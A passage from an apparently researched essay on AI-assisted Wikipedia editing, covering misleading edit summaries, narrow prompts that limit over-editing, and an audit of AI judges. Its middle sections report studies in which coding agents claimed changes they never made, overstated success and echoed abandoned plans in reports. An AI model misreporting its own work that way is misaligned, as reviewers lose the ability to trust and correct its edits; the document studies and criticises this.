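Even so, the summaries would not have helped a patroller much. "Ensured neutrality" doesn't identify any sentence that changed, and a patroller who opened the diff would still have to decide whether the new text was neutral. The middle of the 4-metre summary is more informative, because "streamlined" suggests that some history was removed and the mention of regulatory references suggests new content. But the summary starts with tone and clarity, so someone who read only the first few words would think the edit just polished the prose.

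A later version of Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing drops the 4-metre example and adds a 2026 edit summary from the article on the COVID-19 pandemic in Montreal. The summary describes a new, sourced "Impact" section and lists its topics. A patroller who reads it knows that the article has new content and that the sources need checking, so a chatbot's summary can be useful when it describes the change.

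The volunteers treat an AI-written summary as strong evidence that AI wrote the edit too, since few people would write an article by hand and then ask a chatbot to write the edit summary. This inference is sensible for now, but it would stop working if editors had a tool that suggested summaries for their own edits.

### Claims to have removed promotion

The summary for the arts centre describes the new tone as less promotional. The volunteers complain that models often add promotional language in edits described as removing it. In another version of their catalogue, they say only that this may happen, and give the example of the summary "removed promotional tone" on a rewrite that introduced it. Neither version names the article or gives a count.

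To confirm a mismatch, a volunteer would need the old text, the new text and the summary. Suppose an article calls a stone bridge "world-famous", and a chatbot changes this to "a testament to the valley's enduring craftsmanship" and writes "removed promotional tone" in the summary. The chatbot did delete a promotional word, but the article is still promotional because a longer phrase of praise replaced it. An editor who glanced at the diff and saw that "world-famous" was gone might well be satisfied.

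Volunteers can see all three things on Wikipedia, so there is little reason to doubt that they have found cases like this, though their records can't show how common such cases are.

### How a mismatch can arise

The simplest explanation is that the summary repeats the request. If someone asks a chatbot to improve the clarity, flow and readability of a plot section, "Improved clarity, flow, and readability of the plot section" is an obvious summary, even if the edit changed the plot. The *Anaganaga* summary fits this explanation, but nobody has published the request behind it, and an accurate summary of a good edit could have used the same words.

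The chatbot's summary may also describe the intended edit rather than the differences between the two texts. A language model that writes a summary at the end of its reply has both versions in its input, but it does not necessarily compare them word by word, as diff software does.

There is some evidence for this from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared three records from real programming sessions: the steps an agent said it would take, the steps it took, and its final report. They reduced each record to a sequence of broad actions, such as reading, writing and running commands. For 2,327 sessions they then calculated, in simplified notation,

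> drift = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the work

where a report fits a plan, or the work, to the extent that the same actions appear in the same order. The median was exactly zero, so the reports did not generally favour the plan. But drift rose as agents departed from their plans, and where they had departed furthest, the reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work.

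The formula partly explains this pattern. If an agent carried out every planned step in order, any part of its report that fits the plan must also fit the work, so drift can't be positive. But the formula doesn't guarantee positive drift when agents follow their plans least. We would expect those positive values if agents' reports partly repeat their intentions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that their data don't show intent and don't show that the reports were wrong about outcomes. The measure is also coarse, because a typical report made only four claims.

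According to Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, AI edit summaries conspicuously echo the wording of Wikipedia's policies, or of the maintenance tags that editors put on articles to flag problems, and often list things that the writer "ensured" or "avoided". One inference is that chatbots use this wording because they have learned from Wikipedia's pages, or because a person has pasted in the tag and asked the chatbot to fix the problem. Words such as "neutral" name the standard that the edit is supposed to meet, so a summary made of them reads like the result of a check, although there may not have been one.

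Finally, the person who saves the edit may not have read the diff. The stray "ChatGPT" and the leftover label suggest that two of the editors pasted their summaries without tidying them, but don't show that either skipped the diff. An editor who writes the summary unaided may also skip the diff and describe only what they asked the AI to do.

These explanations can all apply to one edit, and readers can't separate them using only a published summary. Researchers could try to separate them by showing a model the same old and new paragraphs twice, once with the request "improve readability" and once with "make this neutral", and asking for an edit summary each time. Because the paragraphs would be identical, any difference between the summaries beyond the model's usual variation would have to come from the request.

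### Edisum and machine-written summaries

Researchers were trying to generate edit summaries with language models before editors worried much about summaries written by chatbots. Šakota and colleagues built Edisum, a small model meant to suggest summaries to Wikipedia editors. The models in their 2024 work are long out of date, but the work is still useful because the researchers gave the models the changes to describe.

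To train Edisum, a model that writes edit summaries, its developers started with English Wikipedia edits from August 2023. For 100,000 edits that had no summary, they gave GPT-3.5 the sentences each edit had removed and added, along with five worked examples. They told it to describe only what the edit did, not why, because the reason was often impossible to guess. They then trained five versions of Edisum on different mixtures of these summaries and ones written by Wikipedia's editors. Edisum had to be small, with about 220 million parameters, because Wikipedia had few of the processors that large models need and prefers open-source software.

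Three master's students compared four summaries for each of 99 edits, without knowing who or what had written them, and picked the best and the worst. One summary was the editor's own, one came from GPT-4, and two came from versions of Edisum. The students chose GPT-4's most often as the best and least often as the worst. The Edisum version trained entirely on machine-written summaries roughly tied with the human editors. Where the students' choices separated the two, Edisum ranked higher for 22 edits and the editors for 24. The version trained only on editors' summaries did worst, which suggests that the quality of those summaries was low.

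One editor removed the word "however" and wrote in the summary that it didn't make sense there. GPT-4 summarized the same edit as removing "However," from the start of the sentence. Both summaries are accurate, but only the editor gave a reason. In a check of 50 summaries from each source, 70% of the winning human summaries gave a correct reason, compared with 36% of GPT-4's winning summaries.

The same check found that GPT-4 made mistakes even when it was shown the changes. Of its summaries that the students had ranked best, 92% described the edit correctly and completely, compared with only 40% of those ranked neither best nor worst. In that middle group, another 32% left something out and 24% described changes unrelated to the edit. Edisum's worst summaries mostly described unrelated changes too, while the worst human ones were more often unclear. The researchers deliberately chose summaries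 from each rank, so these figures are not overall error rates.

A model also can't determine from a list of changes whether a change was right. GPT-4 summarized an edit about the footballer Romelu Lukaku as "removed incorrect future date", though the removed sentence alone could hardly show that the date was incorrect. A chatbot that called the loss of "probably" a correction would be making the same mistake, with worse consequences.

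Edisum shows that a model working from the changes can describe an ordinary edit about as well as people do, but not how well a chatbot describes its own rewrite. The models described other people's edits, and the researchers excluded edits that were later reverted and edits with very long diffs. A heavy AI rewrite of a whole section could easily fall into both groups.

### Coding agents' accounts of their own changes

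Most research on whether models describe their own changes accurately is about code. Programmers and coding agents usually propose a change as a pull request, which includes a description for the people who decide whether to accept it. This description serves roughly the same purpose as an edit summary but is longer.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), Gong, Pinna and colleagues examined 23,247 pull requests by five AI coding agents. They used a formula to score each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the task. By this measure, 1.7% of the descriptions clearly mismatched the code, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

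That figure is probably too low for this purpose. When the researchers tested the formula on 600 pull requests they had judged by hand, it found only 55% of the clear mismatches. They also counted partly accurate descriptions as matches, although patrollers have to worry about partly accurate summaries.

Their breakdown covers 432 descriptions that people judged partly or wholly inaccurate. The most common fault, at 45%, was claiming a change that the agent hadn't made. Another 22% understated the scope of the change. For refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, understated scope was the main problem, at about 40%. Refactoring is the nearest thing in programming to a request for better readability, so this result is more relevant to Wikipedia than the overall figures.

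Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that AI agents described individual saved changes better than human programmers did. The agents were slightly worse at summarizing a whole pull request, with a similarity score of 0.86 against 0.88 for the humans. These scores measure how similar two texts are, so a description can score well and still get a fact wrong. If the pattern holds for prose, a chatbot should do better at describing one altered sentence than a rewritten article.

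*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the full record of the work behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. This is consistent with the 1.7%, because one bad claim was enough to count a report, the reports often made several claims, and the researchers checked each claim against the record instead of using a formula.

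They also collected 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing some of it properly. One agent edited a form, saw the software build successfully and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still worked the old way. The collection includes only errors that users noticed, so the proportions may differ among errors that nobody challenged.

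In another set of coding tasks, *AgentSWE* (2026) reports that the records contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, all of which had claimed the task was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These results are few, but they suggest that an agent's admission of a problem deserves more trust than its claim of success. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's note that it removed a qualifier would be worth acting on, but an edit described as "all facts preserved" would still need checking.

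Asking a model to look for errors helps, and it helps more if the model is told which kinds to check for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them. When they also gave it a list of error types, it caught 87%, with fewer false alarms.

### How far this carries over to prose

Programmers can check many of an agent's claims by running the code, but editors have no equivalent test for prose. False claims about prose are therefore easier to make and harder to catch, so the problem would be worse on Wikipedia than in code.

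Other differences suggest that edit summaries are wrong less often than coding agents' reports. A coding agent may take dozens of steps across many files before it reports, while a chatbot that refines a paragraph has only two versions to compare and fewer chances to claim work it never did. The 37% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI-written edit summaries are wrong. But edit summaries seem likely to contain the same kind of error, in which the AI does real work but describes it as more successful, or smaller, than it was.

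Summaries of changes to prose do leave things out. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines how AI developers describe changes to their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage their models' risks. Across eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, a reader could not identify 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) from that account. When a mention of the general kind of change was accepted as enough, the number fell to 118 (30%). The other 134 changes were described only in general terms, much as "refined tone" might describe the deletion of an adjective.

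For one revision, the developer published both a marked-up copy and written accounts of the changes. The written accounts left out two of the five material changes, all of which appeared in the marked-up copy. The study covers what organisations publish, so it is evidence about change notes in general, not about chatbots. A framework is also much longer than most Wikipedia edits, and its publisher has a reputation to protect.

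A small study could test this directly for Wikipedia. Researchers would ask current models to refine a few hundred sourced paragraphs and write an edit summary for each, then have people list every change of meaning and count how many the summaries mention. They could also give the old and new paragraphs to the same model in a new chat, without the original request, and ask it to describe the changes. If it reported many more of them than the original summaries did, editors could get better summaries by asking for them in a new chat.

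### People's summaries

Human editors often write poor edit summaries or none at all. Besides the vague and partial summaries in their sample, Šakota and colleagues found that 46% of the edits from August 2023 had no summary. The share was 38% for experienced editors and 74% for people without an account. Some editors pick a ready-made phrase such as "Fixed typo" from a list, and the researchers note that these phrases frequently fail to describe the edit precisely, although the editors don't mean to mislead.

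Intent is just as hard to infer when a chatbot is involved. A false "copy edit" summary may come from a vandal hiding something or from a person who trusted a chatbot's account of its own work, and the diff would not show which. A false summary also does not show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since a model that merely repeated the request would produce the same summary.

A wrong summary may still do more harm than a missing one, because a patroller who reads a paragraph about neutrality and encyclopedic standards can be persuaded to skip the diff. Nobody appears to have measured whether patrollers respond this way. Patrollers who know the volunteers' catalogue may instead open the diff because the summary sounds too good.

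## How far narrow instructions limit the changes

A patroller can learn from an accurate edit summary that a chatbot removed "probably", but only after the article has been changed. A narrower instruction might prevent the removal.

### Two instructions for one paragraph

Take this invented paragraph about the stone bridge, in which footnote 1 cites the local history and footnote 2 a newspaper from 1821:

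> The bridge probably dates from the 1740's.¹ A flood destroyed it's eastern arch in 1821, which the county newspaper called "a grievous inconveniance".²

It has two misplaced apostrophes and a misspelled word inside a quotation. Suppose an editor gives a chatbot a broad instruction:

> Improve the readability of this paragraph.

The chatbot might return this:

> Likely built in the 1740s, the bridge lost its eastern arch to a devastating flood in 1821, a loss that locals called "a grievous inconvenience".²

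The chatbot corrected both apostrophes, and its change from "probably" to "likely" keeps the same degree of uncertainty. But it also removed footnote 1, called the flood "devastating", and attributed the newspaper's opinion to "locals". It corrected a misspelling in the quotation too, although the newspaper may have printed the word that way.

A narrow instruction could be:

> Correct only spelling and punctuation. Do not change any digits, quotations, footnotes or words that show uncertainty, such as "probably". Treat each sentence separately. Do not write a new version. List each correction, with the old and new words. Mention anything else that looks wrong without correcting it.

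A model that followed it would return something like this:

> 1. "1740's" → "1740s"
> 2. "it's" → "its"
>
> Possible problem: "inconveniance" looks misspelled, but it is in a quotation.

The editor can then make two small corrections by hand and look up the newspaper. These replies are invented too, and a real chatbot might do better with the first instruction or worse with the second.

The narrow instruction lists the permitted corrections, so adding "devastating" would clearly break it. But a permitted correction can still change a claim. "The arches, which the flood damaged, are brick" means the flood damaged all the arches. Without the commas, the sentence is only about the arches that were damaged.

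A request to "keep the meaning" leaves what counts as meaning up to the model. If the instruction instead protects particular words, such as digits, quotations and footnotes, an editor can check in seconds whether they are unchanged. Expressions of uncertainty are harder to protect because no list covers them all. For example, "upwards of 33,000" in one of the student essays expresses uncertainty without a word like "probably".

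Editing each sentence separately prevents merging and reordering, so footnotes stay with their sentences. It also rules out some useful edits, such as removing a fact that appears twice.

Asking for a list of corrections gives the editor the most control, because only the ones the editor types in reach the article. The chatbot may still propose deleting "probably" as redundant, but the editor will see that change listed separately. The editor loses this control by asking the chatbot to apply the list, since it would probably generate the whole passage again.

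### Wikipedia's first prompts

Wikipedia editors began testing prompts meant to limit ChatGPT's changes soon after it came out. In December 2022, one editor started the brainstorming page *Using neural network language models on Wikipedia*, which grew during 2023. The editor settled on a prompt that asked ChatGPT to copyedit a paragraph while "keeping the tone and the information as intact as possible".

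ChatGPT usually made the paragraphs clearer and was cautious about removing information, but the text often came back quite a bit shorter. It also moved phrases to make the text more coherent, which could obscure the meaning or introduce grammatical errors. The editor heavily modified the output before publishing any of it, and recommended treating it as a second opinion.

The editor had removed the citations before pasting each paragraph into ChatGPT, so it couldn't move or delete them. But somebody then had to put them all back into text where phrases might have moved.

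One editor's page about ChatGPT advised others to put phrases such as "keep the meaning intact" in their prompts, but still listed copyediting existing articles among the riskier uses. When the editor tried to condense long sections, ChatGPT sometimes repackaged unimportant material despite explicit instructions not to. These are one person's impressions of a chatbot that is now obsolete, and the page gives no counts.

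Wikipedia's brainstorming page allowed editors to paraphrase with a chatbot if they reviewed the result, but in March 2026 English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits rewriting articles with language models, whatever the prompt. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes the discussion among more than 40 editors that led to the change. The guideline permits basic copyediting but warns that even then models "can go beyond what you ask of them", as quoted by Boing Boing. Wikipedia's information page on large language models adds that an unusually long sentence or an odd capital letter may have a good reason that the model might miss.

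### Neutrality edits by GPT-4

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to make 200 Wikipedia sentences neutral with minimal changes. Wikipedia's editors had already edited the same sentences for neutrality, so the researchers could compare the two sets of changes. They used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024.

The researchers used two methods. In the direct one, they gave GPT-4 a summary of the neutrality policy and told it to "make minimal changes". In the other, GPT-4 first criticised the sentence and then rewrote it in response. They tried each method with and without an extra instruction to change as few words as possible.

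| Method | Extra limit | Share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made | Share of GPT-4's removals that the editors also made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No | 77% | 37% |
| Direct | Yes | 67% | 47% |
| Criticism first | No | 89% | 29% |
| Criticism first | Yes | 82% | 36% |

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors removed, but only 37% of its own removals matched theirs. These percentages don't count additions. Excluding very common words, GPT-4 added about eight words per sentence and removed about six, while the editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4.

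The extra limit helped even with the direct method, which already asked for minimal changes. But GPT-4 then left in more of the words that the editors had removed, so it made fewer necessary changes as well as fewer unnecessary ones.

Some of the additional changes altered claims. One sentence began with "Unfortunately" and said that people on Java rarely used a language, especially because they considered it outdated. The Wikipedia editor changed only the first word. With the direct method, GPT-4 changed "especially" to "possibly", which made the reason less certain. With the other method, it replaced the reason with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences", one of the closing "-ing" phrases that Wikipedia's volunteers complain about.

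GPT-4 could also replace praise with more praise. In a caption that called Mathew Brady a "noted photographer", it removed "noted" but added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

Two of the researchers checked 48 of the model's edits by hand and found unnecessary additions in 14, but no invented facts. Most of these additions were hedges or attempts to present both sides. An instruction that protects existing hedges should therefore also forbid new ones.

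#### Where the model may have done better

The editors' versions were not always better. In the earlier example of the herbal medicine clinic, which comes from this study, the editor made the claim more certain and GPT-4 made it less certain, so GPT-4 arguably applied the neutrality policy more faithfully.

In another case, an editor kept the word "gimmick" in a sentence about a wrestler, but GPT-4 changed it to "persona". Ashkinaze and colleagues count this in the model's favour too, but it is a weaker example because "gimmick" is an ordinary wrestling term for a performer's character. In the same rewrite, GPT-4 also called the wrestler's raps "engaging", which is not neutral.

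The researchers then showed 147 people pairs of edits without revealing which came from GPT-4. All the GPT-4 edits came from prompts with the extra limit. Participants judged GPT-4's edit more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. In a smaller trial that allowed ties, people rated the two edits equal in 21% of cases but still preferred GPT-4's edits overall.

These people were not Wikipedia editors, and their task did not include checking sources. Their preference suggests that readers may like over-editing. It also fits the idea that training on human preferences encourages heavy edits.

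GPT-4 was much worse at deciding whether a sentence needed changing, which an instruction like "change only what isn't neutral" requires it to do. When the researchers asked it and two other models to tell biased sentences from neutral ones, the best prompt reached 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models sometimes flagged a sentence as biased because it reported someone else's opinion, such as one about an advertisement that called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

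### Grammar correction, instruction by instruction

Researchers have studied overcorrection most thoroughly in grammar correction. *Exploring Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Grammatical Error Correction* (2023), an early experiment, lists "Rewrite the following text to make it clearer" among its misleading prompts. A request for readability is misleading here because it asks for changes unrelated to errors.

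Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, compared instructions on much newer models. They used 4,384 sentences, mostly by learners of English, for which people had already marked the minimum corrections. The plain instruction was to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. The stricter one was to "Make the SMALLEST possible edit to fix each error" without paraphrasing or changing the style. The researchers then added a list of 25 error types, eight worked examples, or both.

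They report recall, the share of the marked errors that a model fixed correctly, and precision, the share of a model's edits that matched the marked corrections. From these it is possible to calculate how many other edits a model made for every 100 marked errors:

> other edits = 100 × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For Claude Opus 4.6 with the plain instruction, this is 100 × 0.511 × 0.424 ÷ 0.576, or about 38. The table lists errors fixed, then other edits, for three of the seven models.

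| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51 fixed, 38 other | 54 fixed, 55 other | 47 fixed, 57 other |
| Smallest edits | 31 fixed, 13 other | 32 fixed, 17 other | 28 fixed, 21 other |
| Smallest edits, list of error types | 34 fixed, 16 other | 34 fixed, 20 other | 27 fixed, 25 other |
| Smallest edits, examples | 41 fixed, 21 other | 37 fixed, 22 other | 30 fixed, 22 other |
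| Smallest edits, list and examples | 41 fixed, 21 other | 36 fixed, 22 other | 30 fixed, 22 other |

The plain instruction is already narrower than "improve readability", since it mentions grammar and spelling, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made about as many other edits as correct ones. Asking for the smallest possible edits and forbidding rewriting cut the other edits by 62% to 69% in these three models, but they also fixed about 40% fewer errors.

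On Wikipedia, it is usually better to miss some errors than to make wrong changes. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that tests of minimal-edit correction penalise a wrong change more than a missed error, and an encyclopedia has even more reason to do so. Anyone can fix a leftover apostrophe later, but an editor would have to check the local history to discover that "probably" should not have been removed.

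The worked examples recovered some of the missed errors, but the two Claude models also made more unnecessary edits. When the researchers added the list of error types to the bare request for the smallest edits, the number of other edits rose slightly in all three models. One reason may be that the 25 types cover almost everything that can go wrong in a sentence, including word choice, so the list hardly restricts the model. "Spelling and punctuation only" is a much tighter limit, but Karpo and Chernodub didn't test it.

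An "other edit" can still be correct, because a sentence can have more than one good correction. These figures also don't measure whether an edit changed a claim.

#### Text with few errors

Most Wikipedia paragraphs contain fewer errors than a learner's essay, so unnecessary edits make up a larger share of the edits. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) gave models four worked examples and tested them on several kinds of text. The small model Gemma 2 9B fixed about 64 of every 100 marked errors in both learners' sentences and website text. For every 100 marked errors, it also made about 46 other edits to the learners' sentences and about 153 to the website text, which had the fewest errors of their English collections.

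An instruction that works well on a rough draft may do more harm than good on a polished article. A model that finds nothing to correct should return the text unchanged, and Karpo and Chernodub included this requirement in both of their basic instructions. An editor can test a prompt by trying it on a few paragraphs that need no corrections.

#### A hundred versions of a prompt

Karpo and Chernodub also had an AI agent refine their instructions, trying roughly a hundred versions for each of four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt refined on a smaller Gemini model, reached 82% precision on a separate set of learners' sentences, the same as the best model that other researchers had trained specifically for the task. About 18% of its edits still matched none of the marked corrections.

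The refined prompts often helped other companies' models too, but not always. The prompt refined for Gemini 3 Flash made Qwen3 8B so cautious that it fixed only 7% of the errors, down from about 30%. It therefore makes sense for editors to test a copied prompt on their own chatbot before relying on it.

### One sentence at a time

Karpo and Chernodub found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 8B changed more sentences when given them one at a time, even though this left less text to rearrange. Gemini left 34% of sentences untouched when they were sent individually and 51% when 120 were sent in one numbered list. For Qwen, the share rose from 44% to 81%.

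The researchers suspect, but did not test, that a model with many sentences to process gives less attention to each and so mainly corrects the obvious errors. The larger lists also made the models miss more real errors and leave more awkward phrasing unchanged. For the three strongest models, the best balance was about 15 sentences per list.

The models returned a numbered list with one corrected sentence for each original. An editor could get the same format by numbering the sentences of a paragraph and sending them together. This keeps the sentences separate and easy to compare, and avoids the heavier editing that seems to happen when a sentence is sent alone. The benefit might be smaller on Wikipedia, because the experiment used unrelated sentences, and a model given a paragraph may also try to improve the flow between sentences.

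### A request to preserve the original code

Zhu and colleagues tested protective wording in their study of over-editing in code. The ordinary request ended with "Fix and complete my function". The protective version also told the model to keep as much of the original code as possible.

That one clause cut unnecessary changes by about a third, from an average of 19.5% of the function to 13.1%. The share fell in all 50 combinations of models and settings. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting improved most, from about 30% to 16%, while Claude Opus 4.7, whose repairs were already small, hardly changed. Other phrasings of the clause had a similar effect.

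The share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points, perhaps because a smaller rewrite has fewer chances to break something, whereas the models that corrected grammar got worse at their main job. The tasks also differ in how clear the need for a change is. A request to fix a broken function makes clear that something needs changing, but a model looking for grammatical errors has to decide whether each sentence contains one, and a strict instruction makes it more likely to decide that it doesn't.

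The researchers also sorted 530 of the most excessive working repairs by type. In 64%, the model added broad checks or fallbacks, much as GPT-4 added hedges to Wikipedia's sentences. In 35%, it changed what the function returned or how it affected other data, though the function still passed its tests. An edited paragraph can similarly pass a check for grammar and tone after its claim has changed.

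A percentage can understate a reviewer's work. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), another study of code repair, points out that changing one line in three gives the same ratio as changing ten in thirty, although the second takes longer to check. If a narrow instruction halves the share of changed sentences but the editor pastes in a section four times as long, the reviewer has twice as many changed sentences to compare with their sources.

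### Separate corrections in place of a new text

None of these experiments directly compared a list of proposed corrections with a rewritten text, but some related work supports the idea. *FineEdit* (2025) argues that models edit more accurately when they focus on the exact location and content to change. An editor who already knows about the apostrophe in "1740's" can name it in the instruction, but deleting it by hand is quicker.

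Goto and colleagues judged edits one at a time without changing the instruction. They had a model correct the same sentence eight times, split each result into separate edits, and kept only those that appeared often enough. They expected the model to fix a missing "the" the same way almost every time but to vary its stylistic changes. On the website text, the best setting kept an edit only if it appeared in all eight versions. For every 100 marked errors, the number Gemma fixed fell from 64 to 52, and its other edits fell from about 153 to 76.

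An ordinary editor could do a rough version of this by asking a chatbot for its list of corrections two or three times and ignoring any that appear only once. But a correction that appears in every list isn't necessarily safe. If a model regularly treats "probably" as filler, it may propose deleting it every time.

To test this directly, researchers could take a few hundred sourced paragraphs, ask current models for either a new version or a list of corrections, and have people count the changes of meaning in each. They would also need to record which corrections editors accepted, since a list protects the article only if someone rejects the bad ones.

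### How much protection this gives

Narrow instructions reduce over-editing. It fell by about a third in code, where the researchers added one general clause, and by about two-thirds in grammar correction, where they specified what the models must not do. GPT-4's edits to Wikipedia's sentences improved less, but the direct prompt already asked for minimal changes before the researchers added the extra limit.

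An instruction has to restrict the changes themselves, but the "minimal" instruction for the student essays limited only the length. Kaliutau's prompts included instructions to preserve facts and qualifications, but also to reword the text completely, and no list of protections can make a complete rewording safe.

Even a large reduction in unwanted changes leaves a lot to check. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a broad instruction causes an average of three independent unwanted changes in a 300-word passage, which leaves about 5% of passages with none. If a narrower instruction prevents a third of the changes, about 13% of passages will have none. If it prevents two-thirds, about 37% will. Most passages would still contain at least one unwanted change, though real errors cluster, so the true share without any could be higher.

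An editor may not need a chatbot to fix spelling and punctuation. Wikipedia's information page on large language models recommends a word processor or a dedicated grammar checker for proofreading comments on discussion pages, and the same advice makes sense for articles. A basic spelling checker underlines a doubtful word without changing the rest of the paragraph.

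## How reviewers check these edits and what wikis now allow

A reviewer can quickly see what a spelling checker changed, but has to search through the many edits in a chatbot's rewrite to find any that changed a claim.

### One changed word among forty

Suppose an editor deletes only the word "probably" from the article on the stone bridge. The diff highlights one word, and a patroller with a minute to review the edit can use all of it to check whether the date is certain. If a chatbot has reworded the whole paragraph, the diff may highlight 40 changes, which leaves a second and a half for each. A patroller who has just read a dozen harmless synonyms will also tend to expect the next change to be harmless.

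The rewording also makes each comparison harder. If "probably" is missing from a new sentence, the patroller has to check whether the edit removed the doubt or expressed it later with a phrase such as "is thought to".

### An audit of AI judges

Kaliutau tested this effect in November 2026, with AI models as the reviewers. The passages covered 80 topics and ran from 47 to 262 words, and Kaliutau planted one small edit in each that changed a claim. Forty edits changed how certain or possible something was, 29 changed a frequency or quantity ("some streams" became "all streams"), and 11 changed precision ("roughly" became "exactly").

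Four AI judges then decided whether the altered passage kept the original's meaning, under three conditions:

- **Bare edit:** the passage contained only the planted change.
- **Broader rewrite:** Gemma 4 31B had reworded every other sentence but copied the altered sentence word for word.
- **Rewrite with checklist:** the judges saw the same rewrites, with an instruction to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause. They were to reject a text that added or dropped a claim or changed its certainty, even if the gist matched.

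The altered sentence was therefore identical throughout, and the right answer was always to reject it. Outside that sentence, the typical rewrite shared about a fifth of its wording with the original. The judges also saw two control versions of each passage, one that only added a heading and one that denied what the original claimed. They accepted 909 of the 924 added headings and rejected every denial, so they could do the basic task.

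The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage. The totals differ because some requests produced no usable verdict.

| Judge | Bare edit | Broader rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
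| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

To measure the effect of rewriting, Kaliutau compared each topic with itself:

> increase = (topics approved only after rewriting − topics approved only before) ÷ topics with both verdicts

For DeepSeek, the increase was (42 − 0) ÷ 70, or 60.0 percentage points. It was 23.3 points for GLM, 34.2 for Qwen and 35.1 for Gemma. No judge approved a bare edit and then rejected its rewrite. With the checklist, false approvals fell most for DeepSeek, by 76.0 points, followed by Gemma (54.5), Qwen (34.2) and GLM (24.0). Five of these eight comparisons did not meet a standard Kaliutau had set in advance for completeness or for the controls, but all eight effects would have the same direction whatever the missing verdicts were.

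In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this edit on its own. It approved a rewrite that included the edit, calling the change "minor", but rejected the same rewrite when it had the checklist. So a judge can mention a change and still approve it, which is a different failure from overlooking it.

To see how common this was, Kaliutau searched the reasons the judges gave for wrongly approving rewrites. Both the old and new qualifiers appeared in 13 of Qwen's 27 reasons, but in 8 of DeepSeek's 60 and none of Gemma's 61. A word search can't prove that a judge recognised the change, but it suggests Gemma and DeepSeek mostly overlooked it. The checklist could help with both failures, because it lists what to look for and states that a matching gist is not enough.

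Most of the rewrites in a reviewed sample may also have changed the meaning elsewhere. The effect of rewriting would then be more striking, since the judges had extra reasons to reject the rewrites and still approved more of them. The checklist's effect would also be harder to interpret, because a judge could reject a rewrite for one of the other changes and still miss the planted one.

Kaliutau also didn't test the checklist on complete rewrites that kept their meaning, so it may lead judges to reject good rewrites as well. There is a small hint of this in GLM's verdicts on the harmless headings it judged alongside the rewrites. It accepted 74 of 78 without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it.

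#### What the audit can show about people

The audit shows that a judge can give the same altered sentence a different verdict when the surrounding text changes, even when the judge has both full texts and is asked directly about meaning. Patrollers often have less time and aren't asked that question. They probably have the same difficulty, but the audit can't show how often they would miss a change.

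Human reviewers may catch changes that these AI judges miss. A diff highlights what changed, and an editor who knows about bridges may remember that the date is uncertain. In an earlier study of 40 topics, Kaliutau gave AI judges word-by-word diffs, but the checklist reduced false approvals more. This suggests that highlighting alone is not enough for a model, though people may use it differently. The four judges were also fairly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better.

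Researchers could easily test this directly by giving experienced Wikipedia editors the same passages. Each editor would see either the bare edit or the rewrite on a given topic, and half of the editors would get the checklist. Researchers should include some faithful rewrites to measure how many good edits the checklist causes people to reject, and record how long each decision takes.

### Checking an edit claim by claim

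A reviewer can turn the checklist into a procedure for a rewritten paragraph:

1. Put the old paragraph beside the new one. If the same person made several edits in a row, start from the version before all of them.
2. List the claims in the old paragraph, with the footnote for each.
3. Find each claim in the new paragraph, and compare its hedges, numbers and attributions, as well as any comparison or cause.
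4. List everything in the new paragraph that has no counterpart in the old one.
5. Open the cited source for every claim that has changed or is new.
6. Keep the new wording where the source supports it and restore the old wording where only that has support. Reject additions that nobody has explained or sourced.

Take another invented paragraph about the bridge:

> The bridge has five arches.¹ According to the miller's diary, carts often crossed it on the way to the mill.² About 40 people signed a petition for its repair in 1822.³

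A chatbot might return this:

> With its five elegant arches, the bridge was the main route for carts travelling to the mill.² In 1822, 40 residents petitioned for its repair, demonstrating its importance to the community.³

The new version reads well and has no obvious error. Claim by claim, it looks worse:

| Old claim | New claim | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Five arches, source 1 | Five elegant arches, apparently from source 2 | Removes "elegant" and restores footnote 1 |
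| Carts often crossed, according to the miller | The bridge was the carts' main route | Opens the diary, and restores the old claim unless the diary supports the new one |
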